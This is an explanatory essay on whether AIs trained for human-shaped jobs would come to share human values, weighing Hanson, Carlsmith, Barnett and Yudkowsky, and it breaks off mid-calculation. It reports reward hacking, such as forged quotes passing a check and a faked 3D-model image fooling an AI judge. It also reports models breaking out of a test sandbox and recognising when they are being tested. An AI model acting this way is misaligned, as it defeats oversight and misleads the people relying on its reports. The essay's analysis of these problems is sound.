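# Would AI systems trained to fit the human economy come to share human values?

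## The claim and how AI systems are made to fit the economy

Companies build AI systems to do work that people now do for pay, such as answering customers or writing software. Some writers, including the economist Robin Hanson, think we can infer from this what such systems will come to care about. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), a blog post that followed recorded conversations about the dangers of AI, Hanson expects early AIs to share many of our values because they would be "built to fit in human slots". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (January 2024), whose title uses "other" to mean treating someone as an outsider to fear. He wrote that Hanson "moves too quickly" from economic fit to shared values.

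The disputed inference is that, because companies train AI systems to fit the human economy, those systems will have values relevantly similar to human values. "Economic fit" means being useful, acceptable and profitable in roles that human employers, customers and laws define. A system's "values" are the things it pursues for their own sake across situations, as distinct from how it behaves in one role.

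Hanson says only that early AIs would share "many" of our values, and he expects later ones to drift away from us. Carlsmith calls the inference from fitting the economy to sharing human values under-argued, which is weaker than calling it false. He gives the objection about a sentence before turning to a different argument of Hanson's that interests him more. The inference therefore remains in doubt and mostly untested.

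The answer matters because an AI that shares our values has little motive to harm us. It might still make mistakes or follow a bad person's orders, but it would not set out to work against people in general. If training AIs to fit the economy doesn't give them our values, people have to rely on other protections. Hanson thinks law and competition provide most of that protection even among humans, but Carlsmith doubts that they would continue to do so if AIs held most of the hard power. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith allows that a system with quite alien drives might still behave safely, much as image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make errors no person would make. He nonetheless thinks that relying on such drives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seizing control "seems extremely dangerous".

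### How much paid work AI systems do now

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, opening files and operating software along the way, while a simple chatbot only answers. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes close to measuring agents' economic fit directly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the test's 240 projects, which came from freelancers on Upwork and were worth about $144,000 in total. Each took a professional 29 hours on average. Trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

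When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the record at 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

The test measures what agents can do on well-defined, self-contained commissions, and it leaves out physical work and any job that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), their colleague at the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own office tasks, and none met the standard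 the group sets for employees.

Actual use is much lower than the test score might suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that about 5.3% of working hours in the United States involved generative AI in August 2026, according to *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Most of that is presumably people using AI as a tool. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half the workers have adopted it. AI companies use AI more heavily. By Anthropic's own count, its agents' working hours overtook those of its human staff in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

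### Four stages of fitting

Programmers build an AI system as a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then run procedures that change the weights according to some signal of how well the network is doing, rather than writing out the system's conduct line by line. The signal and the people who supply it differ from stage to stage. To see how, suppose a hospital wants an AI purchasing clerk to collect quotes, place orders with suppliers and check invoices against deliveries.

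**Pretraining** comes first. The network processes an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and at each point predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word) by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations. The penalty for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the average penalty.

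The signal therefore comes from everyone whose writing is in the collection, hardly any of whom had an AI in mind, and from the developer's staff who choose what to include. For the future clerk, the collection would include purchasing manuals, emails haggling over delivery dates, and newspaper reports of kickback trials. To predict all this well, the network has to understand honest and crooked buyers equally well. When a corrupt clerk in a novel takes a bribe, the network does best by predicting that he takes it.

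A pretrained network continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor employee. Send it a request for printer paper and it may write a second request for printer paper. **Post-training** turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it to imitate examples, written conversations in which an assistant responds as the company would like. Then come ratings. A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second network, a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$ such that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is

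$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The developer then adjusts the assistant to favour high-scoring responses.

Hired raters make these judgments, and increasingly so do other AI models following guidelines written by the company. Suppose a department head asks the clerk to split a 12,000-dollar order in two, so that neither half needs the signature that hospital rules require above 10,000 dollars. One draft response splits the order, and another declines and says whose signature to get. Raters prefer the refusal, and after many such comparisons the model settles into a persona, a consistent character that it enacts, which in this case is a courteous and rather careful assistant. The ratings measure which response looks better to a reader.

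Adjusting a model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely is called **reinforcement learning**. Developers now apply it to whole pieces of work. The clerk gets a simulated hospital with suppliers and a budget, and attempts the same restocking job many times. Suppose three of eight attempts end with the right goods, within budget, and a matching invoice. Those three score 1 and the other five score 0, for an average of 0.375. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the clerk how to do the job, and it may find methods that no human buyer has written down.

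This signal comes from the engineers and contractors who build the simulation and write its checks, and a check rarely covers everything its author meant. If the hospital requires three competing quotes but the check only counts the quotes in the folder, a forged quote gets the same credit as a real one. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

Good checks for this sort of work are hard to build. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. On OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but badly overrated the new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model but came from an image generator. The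 actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. This judge was used only for evaluation, but a developer who trained a model against a similar judge would be rewarding the model for the fake picture.

**Selection by customers and firms** begins once the product is on sale. Customers buy, complain, renew or cancel, and courts and regulators impose further costs when something goes wrong. This is selection pressure, meaning any process that keeps some AI systems or behaviours and discards others. It also affects training, because developers consider what sold when they shape the next version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives a small example of a change customers are likely to notice. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than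 the previous version.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson argues that the makers and customers of AI roughly choose the "values" implicit in its actions. They see those choices in everyday use and can test them with unusual cases, and they have good reason to keep checking because they mostly suffer the consequences of any mistake.

The hospital's purchasing office tries out two AI clerks for three months. One flags so many invoices that staff spend their mornings clearing its queries. The other completes more orders with fewer disputes, so the hospital keeps it. The hospital judges them on prices, delivery times, complaints and perhaps an audit. If the winning clerk had added forged quotes to a few files and no auditor had caught it, its record would look just as good, and quite possibly better.

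### Acting well, understanding values, holding them

Every signal in these four stages depends on the system's output, such as a predicted word, a reply or a finished order, but the inference's conclusion is about what the system pursues. The two are easy to confuse because "the AI has good values" can mean at least three different claims.

Suppose a supplier's salesman offers the clerk a deal in which the hospital overpays for gloves and the difference goes into the head of department's private account. The clerk refuses and reports the offer. The clerk has acted well at work, and the hospital can verify this by watching. But this may be only norm-following, which means acting as a role or setting requires, whatever one's values.

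The clerk may also understand the values at stake. It can explain why kickbacks are wrong and predict how a nurse or a judge would react to this one. Pretraining makes such understanding very likely, and an examiner can test for it with questions. But this understanding doesn't show that the clerk shares the values, because a competent swindler needs to understand them too.

Holding the values requires more. A clerk that holds them cares about honest dealing, or about the patients whose money it is spending, for their own sake. It would refuse the salesman even if no auditor were near, and even if covering up the deal would raise its score. It would still care if it were moved to a job nothing like purchasing. Only this claim offers the reassurance that makes the inference worth arguing about.

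In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz's account of a debate has Hanson say that AI will probably inherit a lot of our values, because making AIs act as if they had our values is the best way to sell them. This argument moves from how AIs will act to what values they will have. Hanson does have a reply in the Quillette essay, where he points out that people, too, behave strangely in strange situations and deceive when they can get away with it. We deal with this by testing them in unusual conditions and watching them more closely when things change fast. If that is good enough for human staff, perhaps it is good enough for AIs.

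Much then depends on how far the tests can be trusted. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and in most of them the only way to complete the task was to break out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, in 3.1%. This is a steep improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The lower rates might mean that the newer models have come to respect the limits of their job, or that they have become better at recognising tests.

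## Hanson's argument from human-shaped jobs to human-like values

Hanson never sets out in one place how he gets from the jobs AIs do to the values they hold. The steps lie scattered across two magazine essays, several blog posts and a recorded conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. Companies build AIs for roles that people designed for people.
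2. An AI that acts as if it had human values sells better.
3. Steady pressure to act that way eventually gives the AI those values, as it does with children.
4. The firms that make AIs and the customers who use them constantly see how AIs behave, and they test and correct them.
5. AIs that help build later AIs pass these features on.

The argument concludes that early AIs will share many human values. Premises 1 and 2 concern what companies and customers want from AIs, and only premise 3 links AIs' behavior to their values. Under premise 4, people have a way to fix mistakes. Premise 5 extends the conclusion to AIs that people did less to make.

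### Where Hanson makes each claim

In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson responds to the worry that altruism and moral principle keep people from robbing and killing one another, and that AIs might have neither. He argues that AIs "would be designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans", since they have to fit into "roughly-human-shaped social roles". He grants that the likeness is only rough, but points out that people and their organisations also think only roughly like each other. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he adds that early AIs will need to "feel comfortable to humans", and he expects them to share our values, habits and styles of thought.

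But a job uses only part of a person, as Hanson acknowledges. In Lantz's version of the Grace conversation, which Lantz says he edited, compressed and paraphrased, Hanson remarks that each of us creates a work persona and holds back spontaneity and feeling because our colleagues prefer us that way. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that big capitalist firms made work far more regimented while love, friendship and parenting stayed relatively free. If he is right, the job market would strongly push AIs to be punctual and polite but do little to make them loving. Premise 1 could be true and still give AIs only a narrow set of human values. Products such as AI companions might draw on more of those values.

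The claim about sales comes from the Grace conversation, so its source is also a paraphrase. Hanson makes a similar argument there about consciousness. If early customers want AIs that have experiences, he suggests, they will buy AIs that seem to have them, and the easiest way to make an AI seem to have experiences may be to give it some. Grace isn't sure that engineers could add conscious joy as a cheap module. She also doubts that buyers will think much about the long-term ethics.

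Applied to values, the same thought would be that real values are easier to train into an AI than a convincing imitation of them. This probably holds better for some values than for others. For the hospital's purchasing clerk, honesty in every case might be simpler to learn than honesty only when an auditor could be looking. But if the training checks miss most forged quotes, a selectively honest clerk scores higher.

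Premise 3 comes from a comparison with children. As Lantz paraphrases it, we put young humans where they feel pressure to act as if they had our values, "and eventually they acquire our values". School and culture shape them, and people rebel where they can. Hanson asks why the same thing wouldn't happen with AIs. Later in the conversation he says ChatGPT does care about Star Trek versus Star Wars, because we made it care. Grace answers that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson then replaces his claim, which someone could check now, with a prediction that ChatGPT's descendants will care. One reader of *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*, a post linking to the conversation, objected that child-rearing works only because of how human brains grow. Another replied that children learn partly by imitation, which seems to work on language models too.

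Hanson returned to the question of what we can infer from an AI's training after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases their argument that, from knowing natural selection or training produced a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. For instance, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. In the same way, they argue, nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful.

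Hanson thinks this argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants who change, including human ones. He also doubts that prior training is useless for prediction, and that all our influence must come early. People might instead spend a long period reacting to what AIs do and rewarding some of it.

These doubts weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than they support Hanson's. We may be able to predict something about an AI's later wants from its training without being able to predict that it will share many of ours. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable. He reasoned that any creature with limited brainpower needs quick detectors for things that usually help it, and that a new stimulus with the right surface features can trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't obviously explain peacocks' tails,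 let alone poetry or monasticism. Lieder's account is more hopeful for engineers, who could look for such failures in advance. It is less helpful to Hanson, because it implies that a mind can predictably come to want a substitute for what its training was meant to make it seek.

Both magazine essays contain premise 4. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), Hanson says that most AIs are just tools for particular tasks, and that people typically monitor and test the more general agents often and in great detail. He had used the same point in his April Quillette essay against the fear of "foom", a scenario in which one AI finds a way to improve itself far faster than before, becomes an agent, and radically changes its goals. He put the overall probability of this scenario at much less than one percent, partly because owners who heavily test a powerful and very profitable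 AI would be quite unlikely to miss such a change.

Hanson also makes a concession in his April Quillette essay that weakens the premise. Managers can become more self-serving when distant owners can't see exactly what is going on in their business, and economists call what these managers extract "agency rents". Hanson says an AI may likewise become freer to use its powers for its own benefit if its owners can't easily track or understand its work. Owners would then have to offer it incentives, as they do with human managers. Some people fear that the rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and humans, and Hanson answers that the economics literature so far offers no support for this. But that literature is presumably about people dealing with people, who differ in intelligence much less than the AIs in question would differ from us.

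For premise 5, Hanson uses "genes" broadly to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Because we want AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like awe, laughter, friendship, markets and law. When AIs help build better AIs, they "will tend to also endow descendants with such features", he writes in the August Quillette essay.

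This depends heavily on premise 3. An AI that values friendship might try to make its successors value friendship too. An AI that acts friendly only because its makers reward it has no such motive, and may pass on only the friendly manner. The makers could still instruct it to build friendly successors, but then the successors' friendliness would come from those instructions rather than from inheritance, as Hanson's argument requires.

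### How much the conclusion claims

Hanson limits the conclusion to early AIs. He expects AI values to drift along with ours while AIs remain a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once they dominate it. *AI is Acceleration* predicts that AIs will inherit many features from us, but will also change their priorities and win conflicts with their human ancestors.

Hanson's claim is also limited by the word "many", and he never specifies which values he means. His list of awe, laughter and the rest comes closest. In a footnote, Carlsmith asks how alien is too alien, and remarks that Hanson doesn't tend to say. An AI could share many of our values, including our love of music, jokes and markets, and still be indifferent to whether humans survive.

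Hanson's position also depends less on this inference than one might expect. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would look for people they liked, low prices and safety from theft, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks we should judge robots in much the same way once they become vastly more capable than people, and mostly care whether they are law-abiding enough to respect our property. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that others need very little similarity to us to keep peace through trade, contract and law. They need to know what behaviour to expect and to speak languages we can translate. After commenters missed the point, Hanson added a note that he wasn't denying that robots' values make a difference. He thinks that worrying about how much their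 values differ from ours overall distracts people from more useful precautions.

He applies the same reasoning to humans. In the April Quillette essay, he writes that most working adults today might try to kill all the retired people and take their property. He thinks they are deterred mainly by the threat of punishment and social disapproval, and by the fear that one such grab would make another, with different victims, easier. Most of Hanson's case against alarm would therefore still hold if the inference from human-shaped jobs to human-like values failed. That may be why he rarely gives the inference more than a few sentences.

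### The charge that critics "other" the AIs

Hanson wanted to know why people who discuss the danger from AI at length so rarely come to agree. He cites a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in prediction) gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four big risks, and that AI was the only one where long discussion didn't close the gap. After more than a dozen conversations of his own, he concludes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation for the disagreement is how strongly a person sides with humans as "us" against AIs as "them".

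His evidence is that certain opinions go together. He says people who side more strongly with humans tend to expect early AIs to differ more from us and to be more selfish and deceptive. They also tend to think that goodwill keeps the peace among humans, while he credits law and competition. Hanson argues that these correlations would be puzzling if partiality weren't driving them. But someone who first became convinced that AIs will have alien values would probably arrive at much the same opinions. Hanson himself allows that seeing differences can lead to othering, just as othering can lead people to see differences.

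Hanson's *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* traces wariness of AIs to a general human habit of being warier of whatever differs more from the familiar. The habit often made sense among rivals living at the same time, but evolution also selects for creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. Our ancestors had little chance to help descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so evolution never corrected the habit for more distant ones. Hanson counts AIs among our descendants and says the habit is misapplied to them. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for the resulting attitude.

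In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson takes the comparison between AIs and human descendants further. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, and he expects them to change even faster, so that future humans will also be "unaligned" with us. When he asked people why they feared unaligned AIs so much more than unaligned future humans, most seemed to assume that the humans would still share far more of our values, but he found that they couldn't explain much about why.

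Carlsmith replies that the people Hanson is accusing, such as Yudkowsky, are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs, at least if the AIs are sentient, and don't mind that AI minds run on silicon. He then argues that some differences do warrant fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder, and he gets a lot of power, you are right to fear for your children. People have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, and Carlsmith wants us to be very wary of doing so again, but he writes that "not all fear is hatred". Anyone who thinks it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave is also relying on some difference between them.

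Carlsmith also lays out the reasoning behind Hanson's charge of othering. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill us and seize power, or to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary partiality. His conclusion depends on AIs being no worse than future humans in these ways, which he believes partly because he thinks fitting our roles will make AIs resemble us. If AIs instead turn out to have alien and dangerous values, the extra fear will have been justified. The charge of othering therefore presupposes the inference from human-shaped jobs to human-like values and can't be used to support it.

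### Carlsmith's two objections

Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from training AIs for economic roles to AIs having values "relevantly similar to human values". Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too much about law. Legal and social incentives now protect people from murder and violent disempowerment, but Carlsmith questions whether they would "continue to bind adequately" if AIs had most of the hard power.

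In his objection about values, Carlsmith doesn't say which step of the argument fails. Premise 3 is the most likely target of the five, because it is the step from conduct to values, and Hanson supports it with little more than the comparison to children. Carlsmith also doesn't propose what else AIs would come to value, or give evidence that they would.

The objection about law matters because Hanson relies heavily on law. If early AIs don't share our values, he can still appeal to courts, contracts and competition. A court's threat of punishment works because someone stronger than the offender will carry it out, and Carlsmith asks what happens when the potential offenders are the strongest party. Together, the two objections cover both of Hanson's reasons for thinking that AIs would be no more violent than humans. He would need to answer only one of them fully to keep some reason for reassurance.

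A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggested how Hanson might answer the objection about law. Smart people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have diverse interests and don't think of themselves as one side. The same may be true of AIs, so "the AIs" would never hold hard power as a group. A plot would also be risky, since any AI that heard of it might expose it. Another commenter replied that this assumes many robustly aligned AIs. Without them, even if the AIs never unite, the outcome could look the same to us as if they had, because people can lose out badly in a struggle among several powers even when none of those powers is targeting them.

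### Barnett's version

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, is similarly hopeful, but for different reasons. He expects even unaligned AIs to share human social and moral concepts, and to think much as we do in many other respects. He thinks they would probably pursue their aims by seeking legal rights, taking jobs and trading, and that humans could well benefit. He also expects them to be conscious, and sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than people do.

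Hanson's argument depends on AIs continuing to work in roles made for humans. Barnett's would still hold if those roles were completely redesigned, as long as AIs kept thinking in human concepts. Its conclusion is also weaker, because AIs could share our concepts without sharing our values. Barnett can accept this because he doesn't need AIs to want what we want. He compares them to human children, to whom he would happily leave some control of the future even if their values differed from his.

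He does think that good behaviour in models is some evidence of good values. He grants that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good conduct generalises, as one might expect with a person. He also argues that people could align smarter systems, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. They could judge an AI slightly smarter than themselves, shape its rewards accordingly, and then use it to help align the next one. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge badly overrated newer models, which is a small reason for doubt, and motives are presumably harder to judge than bathroom designs.

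### What would count against each premise

All five premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. If firms redesigned work around AIs so that the roles were no longer human-shaped, that would be evidence against premise 1. The hospital's clerk, for example, might come to deal only with suppliers' AIs, in coded bids that no person reads. Its job would then put little pressure on it to think or act like a human buyer.

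Sales figures could count against premise 2 by showing that customers reliably choose flattering AIs over truthful ones, or a clerk that splits orders when asked over one that objects. Grace herself raised a version of this possibility when Hanson asked whether people would pay extra for assistants, cooks and chauffeurs with real experiences. In Lantz's paraphrase, she said people might prefer the "zombie" versions.

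Premise 4 would be weaker if AIs misbehaved for long periods without anyone noticing, or behaved well mainly when they recognised a test. Anthropic found that its newest models express suspicion of being tested more often than other recent models do, which makes good test results somewhat weaker evidence for the premise but doesn't refute it. Premise 5 could be tested by comparing generations of AIs. Developers could let an AI help train its successors with little human correction, then check whether the successors still had the features that people gave the first model. Features that faded within a few generations would count against Hanson, although he expects some drift.

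Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it requires first deciding what would show that an AI has acquired a value. One approach is to train a model to act on a value, then either remove the pressure to do so or put the model in a setting where doing so is to its disadvantage. If the model regularly stopped acting on the value, that would count against the premise, but an occasional lapse wouldn't, since people lapse too. Hanson raises a difficulty for any such test in his conversation with Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that we don't know whether we want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits, and he asks how we could then tell that an AI does things for the wrong reasons. This difficulty also makes it hard for Hanson to show that an AI does things for the right reasons.

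## What "relevantly similar" values would be

In the footnote where he asks how alien is too alien, Carlsmith guesses that Hanson would expect competition among AIs to produce a complex and interesting mix rather than endless copies of one thing. The mix would also keep some legacies of the present. Carlsmith wonders whether a varied collection of office supplies would be much better than endless copies of one, and whether the legacies would be ones we care about.

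The office supplies come from a well-known thought experiment about a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Hanson relies on AIs' likeness to us to calm two fears, that AIs will kill or rob us and that they will fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips. But an AI could resemble us enough to leave us in peace and still turn every planet we don't live on into something worthless. Testing the inference therefore requires first specifying which human values AIs would need to share, and how closely.

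### Which human values

Barnett distinguishes three meanings of "human values". The first is individual objectives, or what each person wants out of life, usually wealth, status and happiness for themselves and those close to them. The second is the rules that let people with different objectives get along, such as laws, institutions and social norms. The third is cultural values, the languages, tastes and styles that differ between societies.

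Barnett draws these distinctions to attack the argument that humans broadly share human values, that AIs without them would be a catastrophe, and that the values are so specific that only exceptional effort could instil them in AIs. He thinks at least one of these claims fails under each meaning of "human values". People don't share individual objectives, and almost everyone who held the objectives of a century ago is dead. People do share basic rules against murder and theft, but these seem natural enough that many civilisations, perhaps even alien ones, would come up with them. He doesn't see why cultural change would be catastrophic unless it also damaged those rules.

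Hanson's inference from economic fit most strongly supports the claim that AIs will take on our rules, since employers want staff who follow them and courts punish firms whose staff don't. It gives much less support to the claim that AIs will take on our individual objectives, since a hospital, for example, doesn't want its AI purchasing clerk to desire a bigger house.

Even shared rules might not protect us. One of Barnett's critics replied that AIs could have a rule against murdering persons without counting humans as persons, just as people have never applied "do not murder" to animals. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from our data and join a legal system that already treats humans as persons. He added that he was claiming only that such rules are not an extremely narrow target, not that AIs would necessarily follow them.

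None of Barnett's three meanings quite covers moral ideals, meaning what people think they ought to want, or would want after careful thought. These can differ greatly from what people do want. *Position* (2026), whose subtitle asks developers to align AI with "our aspirations, not our flaws", describes how this happens under corrupt institutions. Each person there may have good reason to favour relatives and distrust strangers. Once people internalise these attitudes, nepotism comes to seem moral and the corruption sustains itself. An AI that adopted the majority's preferences in such a society would argue fluently for them. If a hospital's staff think it only decent to buy from the director's cousins, an AI clerk that shares their values will think so too, and the patients will be worse off.

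### How close is close enough

People also apply at least three standards for how close an AI's values must be to ours. A safety standard requires values that would keep the AI from killing or disempowering people even when it could get away with it. A human-range standard requires that its values differ from people's no more than people's values differ from one another's. A good-future standard requires that a future shaped by such AIs would be good by our values. Carlsmith similarly divides the AI alignment problem into a "notkilleveryone" part and a "good future" part.

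The paperclip maximiser fails all three standards. Barnett points out that people could still do business with one. An employer could pay it a wage, it would spend the money on paperclips, and both sides would gain. But nothing in its values would stop it from melting down hospital beds once it could do so without losing anything.

Katja Grace fears AIs that just want to make profit, according to Lantz's paraphrase of her conversation with Hanson. Hanson replies that humans already value profit. Grace thinks people mostly want it for the sake of other things, and says she wouldn't like a world where all that happens is a number in a ledger getting bigger. Hanson then asks whether she would be horrified to discover that a wish for respect and status roughly explained her own behaviour.

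His question is a fair one about people, but it doesn't show that an AI's values would be relevantly similar to ours. An AI that works like a firm and wants only profit would share a value with everyone who has run a shop. Its values would still fall well outside the human range, because shopkeepers also want friends, sleep and a decent school for their children. It would respect our lives and property only while violating them cost more than it earned, and the future it would choose is Grace's ledger.

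A courteous employee with no concerns outside the job does better on safety. Suppose the purchasing clerk cares only that its orders are correct and its suppliers are treated fairly, and doesn't care whether it will still be running next year. It has no reason to harm or rule anyone unless the job calls for it. But hardly any human is like this. Hanson says we all hold back our feelings at work, but people also have lives outside it. A world of such clerks would have whatever future their employers chose, and if the employers disappeared, the clerks would presumably keep placing orders. So an AI may be safe with motives quite unlike ours.

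An AI with the values of an ancient Greek citizen would be within the human range by definition. It is less clear whether it would meet the other standards. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz tells Hanson that an average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in today's world after the initial shock, and would come to endorse most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson says the Greek would still be upset that we have dropped his gods, neglect our family lines, talk back to our elders and care more about romance than family devotion. Mowshowitz also says he himself would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC.

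Most of that exchange concerns how the Greek would judge us, but with AI we need to know how he would treat us if he were in charge. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. Carlsmith describes a traditional hope that he would agree this is wrong if we sat down with him and explained why. If the hope is justified, an AI with Aristotle's values might make a good future after enough reflection. Until then it might enslave people, so having values within the human range doesn't guarantee safety. In his next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions Stalin as a human who presumably shouldn't steer the future.

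An AI could also have excellent values and still take power from us. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's description of a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what we would want if we had thought everything through, and that won't let humans stop it. The future it gave us would be good, but we would have no say in it.

Hanson's claim that early AIs will share "many" of our values fits the human-range standard best. Most people who worry about AI want reassurance that it will be safe, and that depends much more on which human values it lacks than on how many it shares.

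### A song, a genre, or something like music

Whichever standard one uses, one must also decide how broadly to describe a value. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson begins with someone who likes a particular song. That person may not mind the song disappearing as long as people still like hip hop, or hip hop disappearing as long as people still like music. They may even let music go if people enjoy something like it that is complex, difficult and impressive and leaves room for skill and expression. Hanson asks where to stop, and says it bothers him that there is no principle for choosing.

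Suppose the AIs of the next century exchange elaborate ways of compressing data, admire the clever ones and compete to outdo each other. No human can hear or enjoy any of it. Two people who agree on every fact about these AIs may still disagree about whether they have kept what we value, because one values music and the other values "something like music". If our descendants must love the same songs we do, almost any will disappoint us, including our own grandchildren. But if they only have to produce something complex and impressive, Hanson's prediction that AIs will inherit our values can hardly go wrong, since nearly any society of capable agents will do that.

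Grace answers that you have reason to preserve whatever you value. Hanson replies that we infer people's values from their choices, so we learn little about how they value options far from any they have faced. When he considers distant alternatives on the ladder, he says, he has no strong feelings about them. But people can lack strong feelings about a remote outcome, as most twenty-year-olds do about their pensions, without having considered it and found it acceptable.

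The purpose of the comparison can partly settle how specific the shared values need to be. For safety, they have to be quite specific. "Respects property" is too broad if the AIs respect only one another's, and "protects persons" is too broad if they don't count humans as persons. For a good future, insisting on the most specific values would rule out almost any change, and few people would want their great-grandchildren to inherit their exact tastes. Hanson's list of awe, laughter, friendship, markets and law mixes the two uses, since an AI's version of laughter could differ a great deal from ours without hurting anybody, but its version of law could not.

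### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks that even a small departure from our values could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he says he would accept a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he believes such a future will happen only if the goals that shape it derive from human morality reliably and in detail. Otherwise, he writes, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth".

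Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery, love and helpfulness, but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything real, would give itself the feelings. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose absence alone would ruin everything, but not that this is true of every value.

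Yudkowsky argues that a successful AI need not develop human-like boredom, even though trying new things is useful. He thinks most goal-driven minds would explore only as much as served their goals, and then stick with the best option they had found. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave us. In the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of having something like our boredom and a low chance of having a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he rates both chances as low. Another commenter complained that he gave no arguments for these ratings. The ratings also concern minds quite different from today's language models, which first learn to predict human writing.

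Hanson wrote in the same thread that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we call the outcome fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us.

A small calculation helps to show when leaving out a value is disastrous. Suppose people care about three goods, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and have 30 units of resources to divide among them. The value to humans is

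$$V=\ln a+\ln b+\ln c.$$

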